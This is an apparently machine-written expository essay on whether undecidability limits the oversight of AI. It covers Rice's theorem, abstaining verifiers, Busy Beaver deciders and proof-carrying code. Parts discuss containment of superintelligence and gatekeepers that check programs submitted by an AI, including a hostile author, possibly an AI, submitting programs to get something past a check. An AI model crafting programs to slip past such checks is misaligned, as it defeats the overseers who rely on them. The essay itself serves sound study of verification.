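# Interactive and Abstaining Verifiers: Does Undecidability Still Limit the Oversight of AI?

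## What Rice's theorem says and what it assumes about the verifier

Program verification tries to establish that a program has a stated property, such as never dividing by zero or never sending a password over the network. The specification states the property exactly, and a verifier is a procedure that examines a program and gives a verdict on whether it meets the specification. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what verifiers can do. If the behaviour of some programs has a given property and that of others doesn't, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program whether its behaviour has that property.

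An AI system runs as a program too, and since 2016 several authors have concluded from Rice's theorem, or from the halting problem on which it rests, that nobody can verify an advanced AI system to be safe. The mathematics is sound, but the theorem concerns a verifier that works alone, must handle any program and must always answer yes or no. Few real overseers work that way. A safety team can decline to certify a system, demand evidence from the developer, question the system, or refuse to examine programs written in an unmanageable style. How much of the impossibility result still holds when a verifier has these options depends on what the proof assumes, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

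### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining, from the text of a program P and an input x, whether P eventually finishes ("halts") on x or runs forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936, in somewhat different terms, that no algorithm can do this for every P and x.

Suppose someone had such an algorithm, Halts(P, x), which always finishes and is always right. A programmer could then use it to write another program, G, which takes the text of a program y as its input and computes Halts(y, y). G loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "does not halt". When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts(G, G) returns. Halts is wrong about G either way, so no such algorithm exists.

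No single procedure can be right about every P and x, but individual programs can still be predicted. For any given P and x, one of the two answers is right, so a procedure that prints that answer without examining either is correct about that case.

### From halting to safety, and to everything else

Safety inherits the problem by way of a very simple program. Pick some action that the specification forbids, such as opening a safe. Given any P and x, write the program T:

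```
T:
  run P on x in an emulator, so that nothing P does reaches the outside world
  open the safe
```

If P halts on x, T reaches its last line and opens the safe; otherwise P runs forever and the safe stays shut. So T is unsafe exactly when P halts on x. Anyone with a verifier that always decided correctly whether a program opens the safe could therefore solve the halting problem without running T, by writing T, giving its text to the verifier, and checking whether the verdict is "unsafe". The halting problem has no solution, so no such verifier exists. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

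Rice's theorem generalizes the same argument. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. For example, "returns the square of its input" is a semantic property, but "is under a thousand lines long" is a property of the code and can be checked by counting lines. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is that no algorithm decides any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

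Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program B has it. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs B on the new program's input. If P halts on x, the new program computes exactly what B computes, so it has the property. If P does not halt on x, the new program never returns anything, just like the looping program, so it lacks the property. A verifier for the property would again decide halting.

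Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato have proved a version of the theorem for the verifiers of software engineering, which check assertions about a program.

### Soundness, completeness and the two sides of "never"

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every program is sound but useless, and one that certifies every program is complete but misleading, since it also approves programs that lack the property. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete and always finishes with a yes or a no.

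For safety the two directions of error are very unequal. Write $B(p,t)$ for the claim that program $p$ performs the forbidden action within $t$ steps. Checking any one such claim is a matter of running $p$ for $t$ steps. Then

$$p \text{ is unsafe} \iff \exists t\; B(p,t), \qquad p \text{ is safe} \iff \forall t\; \neg B(p,t).$$

A verifier can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until a violation occurs, because the record of the run up to that step is conclusive. A property is semi-decidable if some procedure eventually confirms every true case, though it may run forever on the false ones. "It does X at some point" is semi-decidable. It is still semi-decidable when the program can take many inputs, because the verifier can run the first input for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. This procedure eventually finds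 a violation if any input causes one.

"It never does X" is not semi-decidable, meaning that no procedure can eventually confirm every safe program and no unsafe one. Running a program and waiting to see whether it does X can't confirm that it is safe, because even after a million steps without X, the next step could do X. Reading the code can't work for every program either. If such a procedure existed, we could alternate its steps with those of the waiting procedure, which finishes when a program does X. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would eventually finish, and together they would decide safety, which the reduction has already shown to be impossible.

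Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of this asymmetry. A short, readable program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is true, so a sound certificate of its safety would amount to a proof of the conjecture. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that anyone could feasibly run.

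A specification of the form "the system never does X" is a never-property, meaning that one finite run can refute it but no finite run can establish it. Much of what people want from a safe AI system has this form, but some requirements are harder to check, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A program could respond to request number n by simulating P on x for n steps, then looping forever if P has halted and replying otherwise. It answers every request exactly if P never halts, so no general procedure can confirm compliance. Another program could ignore the content of each request, run P on x, and reply once P halts. It leaves requests unanswered exactly if P never halts, so no general procedure can confirm violations either. Pérez-Acle shows that the same is true of confidentiality, in the sense that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. An overseer who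 can choose between specifications does well to prefer a never-property, such as "no request waits longer than a second", whose violations can all be detected by timing the requests.

### The argument about superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (preprint July 2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue from the halting problem that strict containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible. The journal version drew wide press attention. They define a superintelligence as a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether a program R, given the state of the world D as its input, will harm humans. They then build HaltHarm, which is the program T from above under another name. It runs an arbitrary machine on an arbitrary input and then calls an operation that harms humans.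 If Harm existed, it could be used to decide whether the machine halts, which no program can do in general, so Harm does not exist.

This result is a theorem about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, the authors assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as input, and that the language of the machine's own program must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem, letting the machine act only when it will do no harm, is incomputable.

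The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, publicized the conclusion under a title much stronger than the theorem. The paper is more careful in places. It notes that undecidability does not prevent anyone from predicting what particular programs will do, and that approximate methods could reduce the rate of wrong verdicts to any positive level, but not to zero. That last limit is overstated, because a positive error rate is unavoidable only for a verifier that must always answer.

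Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can judge arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write their code so that it is easier to check. Specialists in formal verification (the mathematical proof of program correctness) already do this, and have verified an operating system that way. In a forum thread, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, one of the people who wrote the response argued more bluntly that the original reasoning proves too much, because it would imply that nobody can show any property of any program.

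Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered it with their assumption about universal machines. A superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, so verifying that one system would mean verifying all other programs too. They also reject limiting verification to restricted classes of programs. They argue that formal verification works for things like train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a language that can express any computation, and has the whole state of the world as its input. CSER replied that engineers could build the AI so that it does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that it does not need to execute them to solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, carry out any program, but it does not follow that people carry out programs at random.

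The counter-reply seems right about the logic, and its argument can be extended. Being able to run any program does not by itself make a system's safety undecidable. A web browser runs whatever script a page contains, and a script can express any computation. If the browser gives scripts no instruction for deleting the user's files, no script can delete them, and one proof about the browser covers every script. Real browsers have bugs, but those are faults in particular code. The conclusion of Alfonseca and colleagues follows only if the outcome of the arbitrary program can trigger the harmful operation. If it can, fixing the program R does not remove the problem, because its input D can still be arbitrary and no procedure gives the right verdict for every D.

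CSER's reply is now less accurate as a description of what AI systems need to do, because agents built on language models routinely write and run their own code. Pérez-Acle assumes this setting, in which an assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper has to decide which of them may run. Designers of such an agent can hardly promise that it executes no arbitrary subroutines, but they can still choose which checks the subroutines must pass.

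### How rare are the hard cases?

CSER also claimed that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. The best evidence on this claim is an example that Alfonseca and colleagues had chosen for the opposite purpose. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine (the simple abstract computer Turing used to define computation) with n internal states can run before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. No algorithm can do this for every n. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues could still point to about 40 five-state machines that appeared to run forever but that nobody had proved to do so. They suggested that if machines this small cannot be analysed, a superintelligence surely cannot be either.

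Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since settled all of them. Their proof, which the proof-checking program Coq has verified, establishes whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. Because no universal method exists, the collaboration wrote many special-purpose programs, each good at recognising some family of machines. These programs settled all but 13 machines, and people had to find individual proofs for those.

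The result mostly supports CSER, though "deliberate effort" is too strong, because nobody designed those 13 machines. They turned up in an exhaustive list, and one of them settles into its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps of apparently chaotic behaviour. For some six-state machines, halting is still an open question that the collaboration believes to be mathematically hard. But such cases are rare. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be adversarial rather than typical. This is more reassuring for an engineer checking a colleague's work than for an overseer who suspects that the program's author, possibly another AI, is trying to get something past the check.

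Studying one particular program does not always help either. The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, by pron (the programmer Ron Pressler), describes a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no proof from those axioms can establish that it does. One version needs 1,919 states, comparable to a Python program of one or two hundred lines, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a later one with 748. The analogy with Pythagoras therefore doesn't hold for every program, since some resemble the unprovable statements instead. This is of little practical concern, because an overseer can reject a safety-critical program that depends on the consistency of set theory.

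### Is harm a semantic property?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to Alfonseca and colleagues on different grounds. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and Fox doubts that intelligence or containment is one. Two programs may compute the same function, one in a second and the other in a year, and Fox would not call the slow one intelligent. A program might also write a dangerous secret into its memory, erase it, and give a harmless output. Its output would match that of a program that never wrote the secret, but anyone watching the memory would learn it.

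The objection counts against a side claim of Alfonseca and colleagues, that nobody can decide whether a machine is superintelligent, because they derive that claim from Rice's theorem. It does less damage to their theorem about harm, which they prove directly from the halting problem without assuming that harm depends only on the function computed. That proof does require that running P be harmless in itself, which would take some care to arrange under Fox's definition of a leak. A property that falls outside Rice's theorem may still be undecidable. Fox expects containment to be undecidable and denies only that Rice's theorem proves it.

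Later papers have drawn broader conclusions from the same source. They include *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). Another is Agarwal (2026), which gives an undecidability result for systems that can run any program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises that result.

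### What the proof assumes

All these arguments hold only under the five conditions that the reduction requires. An overseer can avoid each condition, but only by giving something up.

| Assumption about the verifier | Permission that drops it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| It always halts | To search without a deadline | An answer may never come |
| It has only two verdicts, yes and no | To decline ("don't know") | Some safe programs go uncertified |
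| It gets no help from the system's maker | To demand a certificate, or to ask questions | The maker has to supply evidence, and the verifier cannot trust it unchecked |
| It admits any program | To restrict what it will examine | Safe programs outside the permitted class are turned away |
| Inputs and running time have no bound | To set limits on both | The guarantee ends at the limit |

The requirement that the verifier always halt matters because without it a semi-decision procedure is possible. According to *Solving the Unsolvable* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2011), Microsoft's tool Terminator proves that real programs terminate and has found some very subtle errors in the company's software. Terminator itself is not guaranteed to terminate on a given program, so in practice its users would set a time limit and treat a timeout as "don't know".

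"Don't know" is already a third verdict, and it blocks the argument that began Turing's proof. The program G works by doing the opposite of what the verifier predicts, and "don't know" has no opposite. The special-purpose programs of the Busy Beaver collaboration rely on this third verdict, and each returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*).

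The reduction implicitly assumes that the verifier gets no help from the program's maker, because the verifier receives only the text of T. If whoever submits a program must also submit a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a simple checker can test, then the submitter has to do the hard work of finding that evidence. The asymmetry of "never" still remains. Pérez-Acle proves that checkable certificates can cover exactly the semi-decidable properties, so every violation of a never-property can have a certificate, but no sound scheme provides one for every safe program.

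The reduction also needs the verifier to accept T as input, with an arbitrary P inside it, but a verifier can refuse. Coq, which checked the Busy Beaver proof, is also a programming language. Its type system, a set of rules about how the parts of a program may fit together, admits only programs that are certain to halt. Coq rejects any program that breaks these rules, even if it would have halted.

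Rice's theorem allows programs unbounded running time, but every real computer has finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ configurations, so without outside input it must eventually halt or repeat itself, and every question about its behaviour is decidable in principle. A time limit of N steps also makes the program's behaviour decidable, with less computation, because the verifier can run the program for N steps and observe what it does. In general, the verifier cannot do better than that. Consider a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "safe", and stays idle if the verdict is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives comfortably within the limit is wrong. An always-correct verifier must therefore take roughly N steps on that program, so reading code cannot reliably be faster than running it in a sandbox. A verifier that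 is always faster must decline to judge some programs or be wrong about them.

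## Verifiers that may answer "don't know"

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and a claim about it, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know". A verifier that always abstains, or returns "don't know", is still sound, as is one that rejects every program. The interesting quantity is therefore coverage, the share of cases in which the verifier gives a verdict.

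Coverage can't be complete, because for any sound verifier we can write down a safe program that it misses.

### A safe program that the verifier misses

Let V be a sound verifier for the specification "never opens the safe". It returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". The program D resembles the one that showed why checking a program can't always be faster than running it, but D also has an instruction for "don't know":

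```
D:
  run V on the text of D
  if the verdict is "safe": open the safe
  otherwise: stop
```

D needs access to its own text. The programmer can easily provide it by writing a template with a gap, filling the gap with the template's text, and having the program rebuild its full text from the two parts.

If V returned "safe" for D, D would open the safe, and V would have certified an unsafe program, which a sound verifier never does. So V returns something else, and D stops without touching the safe, which makes D safe. A verdict of "unsafe" would be a false alarm, so if all of V's verdicts are correct, V must return "don't know".

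G forced Halts into an error, but D only forces V to abstain, which leaves one safe program without a certificate. The argument works even if V sometimes runs forever. If V never finishes on D, then D never gets past its first line and never opens the safe.

D's safety is easy to establish. If V always finishes, so does D, and anyone who runs D in a sandbox can watch it stop. A verifier with somewhat more time than V could also run D until it stops and certify D as safe.

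D also does nothing useful, so an overseer loses little by rejecting it, but the same construction works for useful programs. If B is any safe program, such as one that computes a payroll, we can change D's last line to "otherwise: run B". V can't return "safe" for the new program either, so if V always finishes, the new program does exactly what B does after a short delay. For every safe behaviour, there is therefore at least one program with that behaviour that V fails to certify. V may well certify B itself, because whether V abstains depends on how the code is written as well as on what it does.

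### Why a list of exceptions does not help

We know that D is safe, so we can extend the verifier to certify it, but the extended verifier will fail to certify another safe program. Let V₁ be a verifier that returns "safe" if the submitted program matches D letter for letter, and otherwise runs V. V₁ is sound and certifies one more program than V. But V₁ has its own diagonal program, D₁, which runs V₁ on the text of D₁. Adding D₁ as a second special case gives V₂, which fails to certify its own diagonal program, D₂. A short rule generates this whole infinite series, so we could add every program in it at once. The resulting verifier is still a single program, so the template produces another safe program that this verifier fails to certify.

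Computability theorists have a name for sets that behave like this. Write $W_e$ for the set of programs that procedure $e$ certifies. A set $S$ of programs is productive if some computable function $f$ satisfies, for every $e$,

$$W_e \subseteq S \implies f(e) \in S \setminus W_e.$$

Whenever a procedure certifies only members of $S$, the function $f$ turns the procedure's text into a member of $S$ that the procedure misses. For safe programs, $f$ pastes the text of V into the template for D, which requires no understanding of how V works. Productivity thus gives a method for finding a safe program that any given sound verifier misses, while Rice's theorem implies only that such a program exists.

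It follows that there is no best sound verifier. Cousot and colleagues reach the same conclusion without self-reference. If V fails to confirm a true claim about some program Q, a verifier that answers "true" in that one case and gives V's answer everywhere else is sound and strictly better. So only a verifier that confirms every true claim could be the best, and their version of Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for any non-trivial claims about what programs compute. Their argument shows that a better verifier exists, but building it requires knowing that Q has the claimed property. The builder does know that D has the property, provided that V is sound.

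None of this helps an author who wants to get a dangerous program approved. D is harmless, and a sound V never certifies an unsafe program, no matter who wrote it or how cleverly. A hostile author can still lower the coverage by submitting programs on which V abstains.

### How often must a verifier abstain?

Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs, since changing a comment in D gives another such program. This doesn't show how common they are. Perhaps a verifier could abstain only on rare, unusual programs.

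*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) gives a fast algorithm that determines whether a machine halts for almost all Turing machines of one common kind. The share of machines it settles approaches 100% as the number of states n grows. These machines write 0s and 1s on a tape that has a left end and continues forever to the right. If the head moves left from the leftmost cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends without counting as a halt.

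The algorithm runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape, or repeats a state, which takes at most about n steps. The algorithm reports the outcome if the machine halted or fell off, and abstains if a state was repeated.

A verifier rarely has to answer "don't know" about a randomly chosen machine. When such a machine enters a state for the first time, its next instruction doesn't depend on its earlier steps, so the head is equally likely to move left or right. A machine with a very large number of states rarely repeats one early on, so for a long time its head moves like a random walk. Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk, starting at the leftmost cell, eventually steps off the end with probability 1. Half of all machines fall off on their first step, because their first instruction moves the head left. By the third step, about five in eight have fallen off.

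So the near-perfect coverage comes from recognising machines that crash almost at once. Machines that really halt make up a vanishing share of the total. For almost all machines, the same method also settles another classic undecidable question, whether a machine computes a function with only finitely many valid inputs. It works because a machine that falls off the tape after a few steps cannot have read a long input.

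The argument fails if the tape has no left end. For two-way tapes, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee coverage of only 13.5% of machines, those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. (An n-state machine has 2n instructions, each leading to one of n states or to the halt state. The chance that none leads to the halt state is $(n/(n+1))^{2n}$, which tends to $1/e^2$.) They find this sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory, and they note a similar effect in ordinary programming. If every text counts as a C++ program, then almost every C++ program is trivial, because a syntax error stops it from compiling.

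In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) try to remove the dependence on such accidents by requiring the programming language to be optimal. This means roughly that it can express whatever any other language can, with programs that are longer by at most a fixed number of bits. Junk can't make up nearly all of the texts in an optimal language. For every such language and every algorithm, the share of programs on which the algorithm answers wrongly or not at all stays above some positive level as programs get longer.

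They prove a stronger result for algorithms that never err, on the further condition that a program that always finishes can translate from other languages. The undecided share then has a single positive lower bound that holds for all error-free algorithms. Algorithms that may err have no such common bound. For any target, however small, some algorithm gets its share of failures down to about that target at infinitely many program lengths. An overseer who insists on never being wrong therefore gives up some coverage.

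The proof for error-free algorithms uses programs that search for short descriptions of strings. For each string x, let the program Pₓ look for a program less than half as long as x that prints x, and halt if it finds one. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so nearly every Pₓ runs forever. But a sound verifier can confirm this for only finitely many x. If it could confirm it for infinitely many, we could write a program that goes through the confirmed cases until it reaches a string longer than 2N bits, then prints that string. This program consists of a fixed part and the number N, which takes about log N bits, so for large N the whole program is shorter than N bits. That is a contradiction, because the verifier has confirmed that no program of N bits or fewer prints the string.

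So the verifier abstains on almost every Pₓ. In the languages that the theorem covers, Pₓ is longer than x by a fixed number of bits, c, so these programs make up at least roughly 2⁻ᶜ of all programs of their length. This lower bound can be very small. If the search program takes 100 bits to write, the bound is less than one in 10³⁰. The theorem rules out coverage that approaches 100% as programs get longer, but a verifier could still settle 99.9999% of programs of every length.

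The two results establish that coverage depends on the supply of programs as well as the verifier, and that changing the supply can move coverage from a guaranteed 13.5% to nearly 100%. Neither result describes programs that anyone would submit for approval, since a randomly generated machine that falls off its tape is nothing like a web server.

### Building a verifier from approximations

Many practical verifiers rely on abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. It replaces the exact set of values a variable can take with a coarser description that is easy to compute. This description may include values the variable never takes, but it never omits one that the variable can take. Interval analysis, a simple case, keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each variable's value.

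Suppose that the specification is "never divides by zero", and that someone submits this program:

```
x = 1
while x < 100:
    y = 1000 / x
    x = x + 2
```

When the program reaches the loop, x lies in the interval [1, 1]. After one pass x may also be 3, so the analysis extends the interval to [1, 3], then to [1, 5], and so on up to [1, 101]. Only values below 100 pass the loop test, so x lies in [1, 99] at the division. Adding 2 gives [3, 101], which is already inside [1, 101], so the interval stops growing. An interval that another pass does not enlarge contains every value x can have at that point in the code, however long the program runs. Zero is not in [1, 99], so the verifier certifies the program.

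If the first line is changed to x = −99, the interval settles at [−99, 101], and at the division it is [−99, 99], which contains zero. The verifier returns "don't know". Returning "unsafe" would be wrong, because the interval can contain values that x never takes. Here x takes only odd values and skips from −1 to 1, so the program never divides by zero.

We can fix this by having the verifier also track whether x is odd or even. x starts odd and adding 2 keeps it odd, so it can never equal zero, and the improved verifier certifies the variant. Now consider a loop that starts at −100 and counts up in steps of 3. Here x also skips zero, going from −1 to 2, but it alternates between even and odd, so the verifier abstains until we add a check for remainders on division by 3. Each addition lets the verifier certify more programs but takes more computing time, and the diagonal argument shows that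 however many we add, it will still abstain on some programs.

The programmer can also make the repair by splitting the variant that starts at −99 into two loops, one that runs from −99 to −1 and another that sets x to 1 and continues to 99. The new program performs the same divisions in the same order, and plain interval analysis certifies both loops.

Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, prove general versions of both observations. They study the programs on which an analysis loses no precision for a given set of inputs, meaning that its result is as tight as if someone had computed the exact set of outcomes and only then rounded it to an interval. The analysis raises no false alarms on these programs. For any abstraction that is neither exact nor completely uninformative, the set of such programs is productive, so nobody can list all of them in advance. But some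 listable family of programs covers the set, meaning that for every program in the set, the family contains one that computes the same function. The obstacle to listing the set is the variety of ways to write the code, which a programmer can often get around by rewriting. Having to rewrite is still a nuisance in practice, and Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite an earlier author's warning that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a program can alter the result of an analysis.

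### Finding a claim and checking one

In the example, interval analysis found the interval [1, 99] and checked that zero lies outside it. Cousot and colleagues separate these two tasks. In their terms, an analyser takes a program and must produce a true claim about it, while a verifier takes the program and a claim that someone else proposes. One can easily turn an analyser into a verifier by running it and checking whether the proposed claim follows from the one it found.

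Building an analyser from a verifier is harder than the reverse. If there are finitely many possible claims, we can try each one on the verifier and keep the strongest it confirms, provided the verifier meets some mild consistency conditions. If there are infinitely many, no general method exists. The paper's counterexample uses the claims "P halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, plus a trivial claim that is true of every program. The verifier only has to run P for n steps, and it never misses a true claim. An analyser of equal strength would have to return the exact number of steps whenever P halts and the trivial claim whenever P runs forever, which would solve the halting problem.

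Rice's theorem does not rule out this verifier, because the number of steps a program takes is not part of the function it computes. The verifier also depends on someone else to propose a good n, which is the idea behind demanding a certificate.

### Settling for a rougher answer

Accepting a much less exact verdict does not always remove the need to abstain, as *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics* (Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang, 2021) shows. On a suitable model of computation, such as single-tape Turing machines, no algorithm can accept every program whose running time grows like n log n and reject every program whose running time grows like n², even if any answer is allowed for all other programs.

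Besides running time, the generalised theorem covers logical invariants, which are relations between variables that always hold at a given point in a program. This partly answers Fox's objection that Rice's theorem concerns only the function computed, but the generalised theorem applies only to ways of describing programs that meet two technical conditions. One is that some interpreter can run any program while preserving whatever the description records. The theorem doesn't cover, for example, the number of different variables that a program uses.

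If an abstaining verifier always finishes, an algorithm can recognise the programs it doesn't certify by running the verifier. If the verifier is also sound, these include every unsafe program. By the theorem, they must then also include at least one program with each safe behaviour. The payroll version of D was one example. Baldan and colleagues extend the result from what programs compute to how fast they compute it, and to any other description that meets their conditions.

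### The fifth Busy Beaver value as a measured case

How well abstaining verifiers do on real collections of programs has to be tested. The proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value is an unusually good test because its collection of programs is complete and every verdict has a proof. The collaboration completed it in Coq in 2024 and published it as a paper in 2025. The proof established that any five-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps.

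There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the instruction table of a five-state machine. Many of these tables differ only in instructions that the machine never reaches or in the names of its states. Leaving out such duplicates, and machines that plainly have no way to halt, Blanchard and colleagues arrived at the 181,385,789 machines that they had to settle. Their special-purpose programs, which they call deciders, worked as a chain, and each left its UNKNOWN cases to the next. In slightly simplified form, the chain did the following:

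| Stage | Machines settled | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 175,373,810 | 6,011,979 |
| Approximating the tape by short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 | 6,837 |
| Approximating the tape by repeated words | 6,577 | 260 |
| Approximating the tape by finite automata, plain or weighted | 40 | 220 |
| Running the machine until it halts | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 24 |
| Reducing the machine to one already settled | 24 | 0 |

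The loop detector settles 96.7% of the machines. It runs a machine for a fixed number of steps and records its state, the symbol it reads and the position of its head. If the machine halts in that time, it is settled. Otherwise the detector looks for a sequence of states and symbols that occurs twice in a row. If the head was in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine is in a cycle. If the head was at the same outer edge of the visited tape both times, the machine is repeating the sequence while moving along the tape. In either case it will never halt. If the detector finds neither pattern, it returns UNKNOWN.

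The deciders that approximate the tape use abstract interpretation. They look for a set of configurations (the state, head position and tape contents) that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and is closed, meaning that one step from any member leads to a member. A machine that starts inside such a set never halts. The interval [1, 101] served this purpose for the loop above. These deciders differ in how they describe the set, and a richer description works for more machines but takes longer to find. For the 40 machines in the fourth row of the table, the Coq proof includes sets that were found beforehand, and Coq only checks them, so finding and checking are separate here too.

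Coq verified that the deciders are sound and then ran them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Earlier work shows why formal verification was worthwhile. In his 1983 proof of the fourth value, Allen Brady studied long printouts for the last remaining machines until he was satisfied that none would ever stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines open, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and other people had great difficulty confirming its results. He was close to right, since all 13 machines that finally needed individual proofs were either among his 43 or among those he claimed to have solved by hand.

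The deciders left only 13 of 181 million machines undecided, but that doesn't show how well they would do on other machines. The collaboration spent two years designing the deciders around the five-state machines that were still unsolved. The percentages also depend on whether one counts all 16.7 trillion tables or only the entries on the shorter list. A machine whose first instruction is to write a 0, move right and stay in the same state will move right forever, whatever its other instructions are. One in 21 of the tables begins that way, but the shorter list has one entry for all of them.

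The difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. With four states, the loop detector settles 97.6% of the machines and two more deciders settle the rest, so no machine needs an individual proof. With six states there are about 33 billion machines, and Blanchard and colleagues had already needed about 2,000 individual proofs by the time of their paper. On 30 October 2026, the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page listed 608 groups of equivalent six-state machines as open, 1,303 machines in all. An earlier version of the page gave 1,314 groups for January. The collaboration has relied more on AI for these machines than it did for the five-state ones, both to find proofs and to formalise them. For seven states, the wiki lists 12,765,773 machines as undecided.

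More computing time alone has achieved little on the six-state machines. One contributor reran an existing tool with much larger limits on 2,728 open machines and solved 11, while a new version of the finite-automaton method solved 113 of 1,534 when its author first applied it. Waiting for machines to halt doesn't work as a general strategy either. Every five-state machine that halts does so within 47 million steps, which a laptop can simulate easily, but the longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes so many steps that the number can only be written with towers of exponents. Searching for proofs up to a fixed length has the same drawback because, as pron points out, no algorithm can compute for every size of machine how long the shortest proof of halting may have to be.

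Some of the remaining cases may stay open for a long time. A six-state machine named Antihydra in effect computes a sequence that starts at 8, multiplying each even number by 3/2 and replacing each odd number x with (3x − 1)/2. It halts if and only if, at some point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Assuming that odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails, Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra ever halts at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. Most overseers would accept those odds, but a sound decider still has to return UNKNOWN, because nobody has proved that the sequence behaves like coin tosses, and bad probabilistic models can assign a 100% chance of halting to machines that provably run forever.

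## Demanding a certificate with the program

For 40 of the five-state machines, Coq only checked evidence that other software had found beforehand. An overseer can require the same division of labour by approving only programs that come with evidence of their safety.

The evidence is called a certificate, and whoever supplies it is called the prover. The prover may be careless or hostile, so the verifier must be able to detect a bad certificate by itself. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1990s, when they wanted operating systems to run code written by strangers.

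### Proof-carrying code

The kernel, the core of an operating system, can read and write all of a computer's memory. Applications run faster if they can place small programs of their own inside it, but one bad write there can bring down the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe a way for a kernel to accept such programs safely, which they call proof-carrying code. It has four steps:

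1. The host (here the kernel) publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, the axioms and rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which lists what the host guarantees whenever it starts the program.
2. The producer applies the procedure to its program and proves the resulting statement.
3. The producer sends the program and the proof to the host.
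4. The host applies the same procedure to the program it has received and checks that the proof establishes that statement. If it does, the host runs the program without any further checks.

In the paper's own example, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry consists of a tag and, 8 bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel puts the address of the tag in r0 before it starts the program. In slightly simplified form, the program adds 1 to the data word if it is allowed to:

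```
data = memory[r0 + 8]
tag = memory[r0]
data = data + 1
if tag == 0: stop
memory[r0 + 8] = data
```

The procedure works backwards from the last line. The write is safe if the address r0 + 8 is writable. The line before skips the write when the tag is zero, so the requirement weakens to "if the tag is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable". Adding 1 to a number needs no permission, and each of the two reads adds the requirement that its address be readable. The producer therefore has to prove that, whatever r0 and the memory contain, the precondition implies

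$$\text{readable}(r_0) \land \text{readable}(r_0+8) \land \big(\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{writable}(r_0+8)\big).$$

The precondition grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short, and Necula and Lee's checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds.

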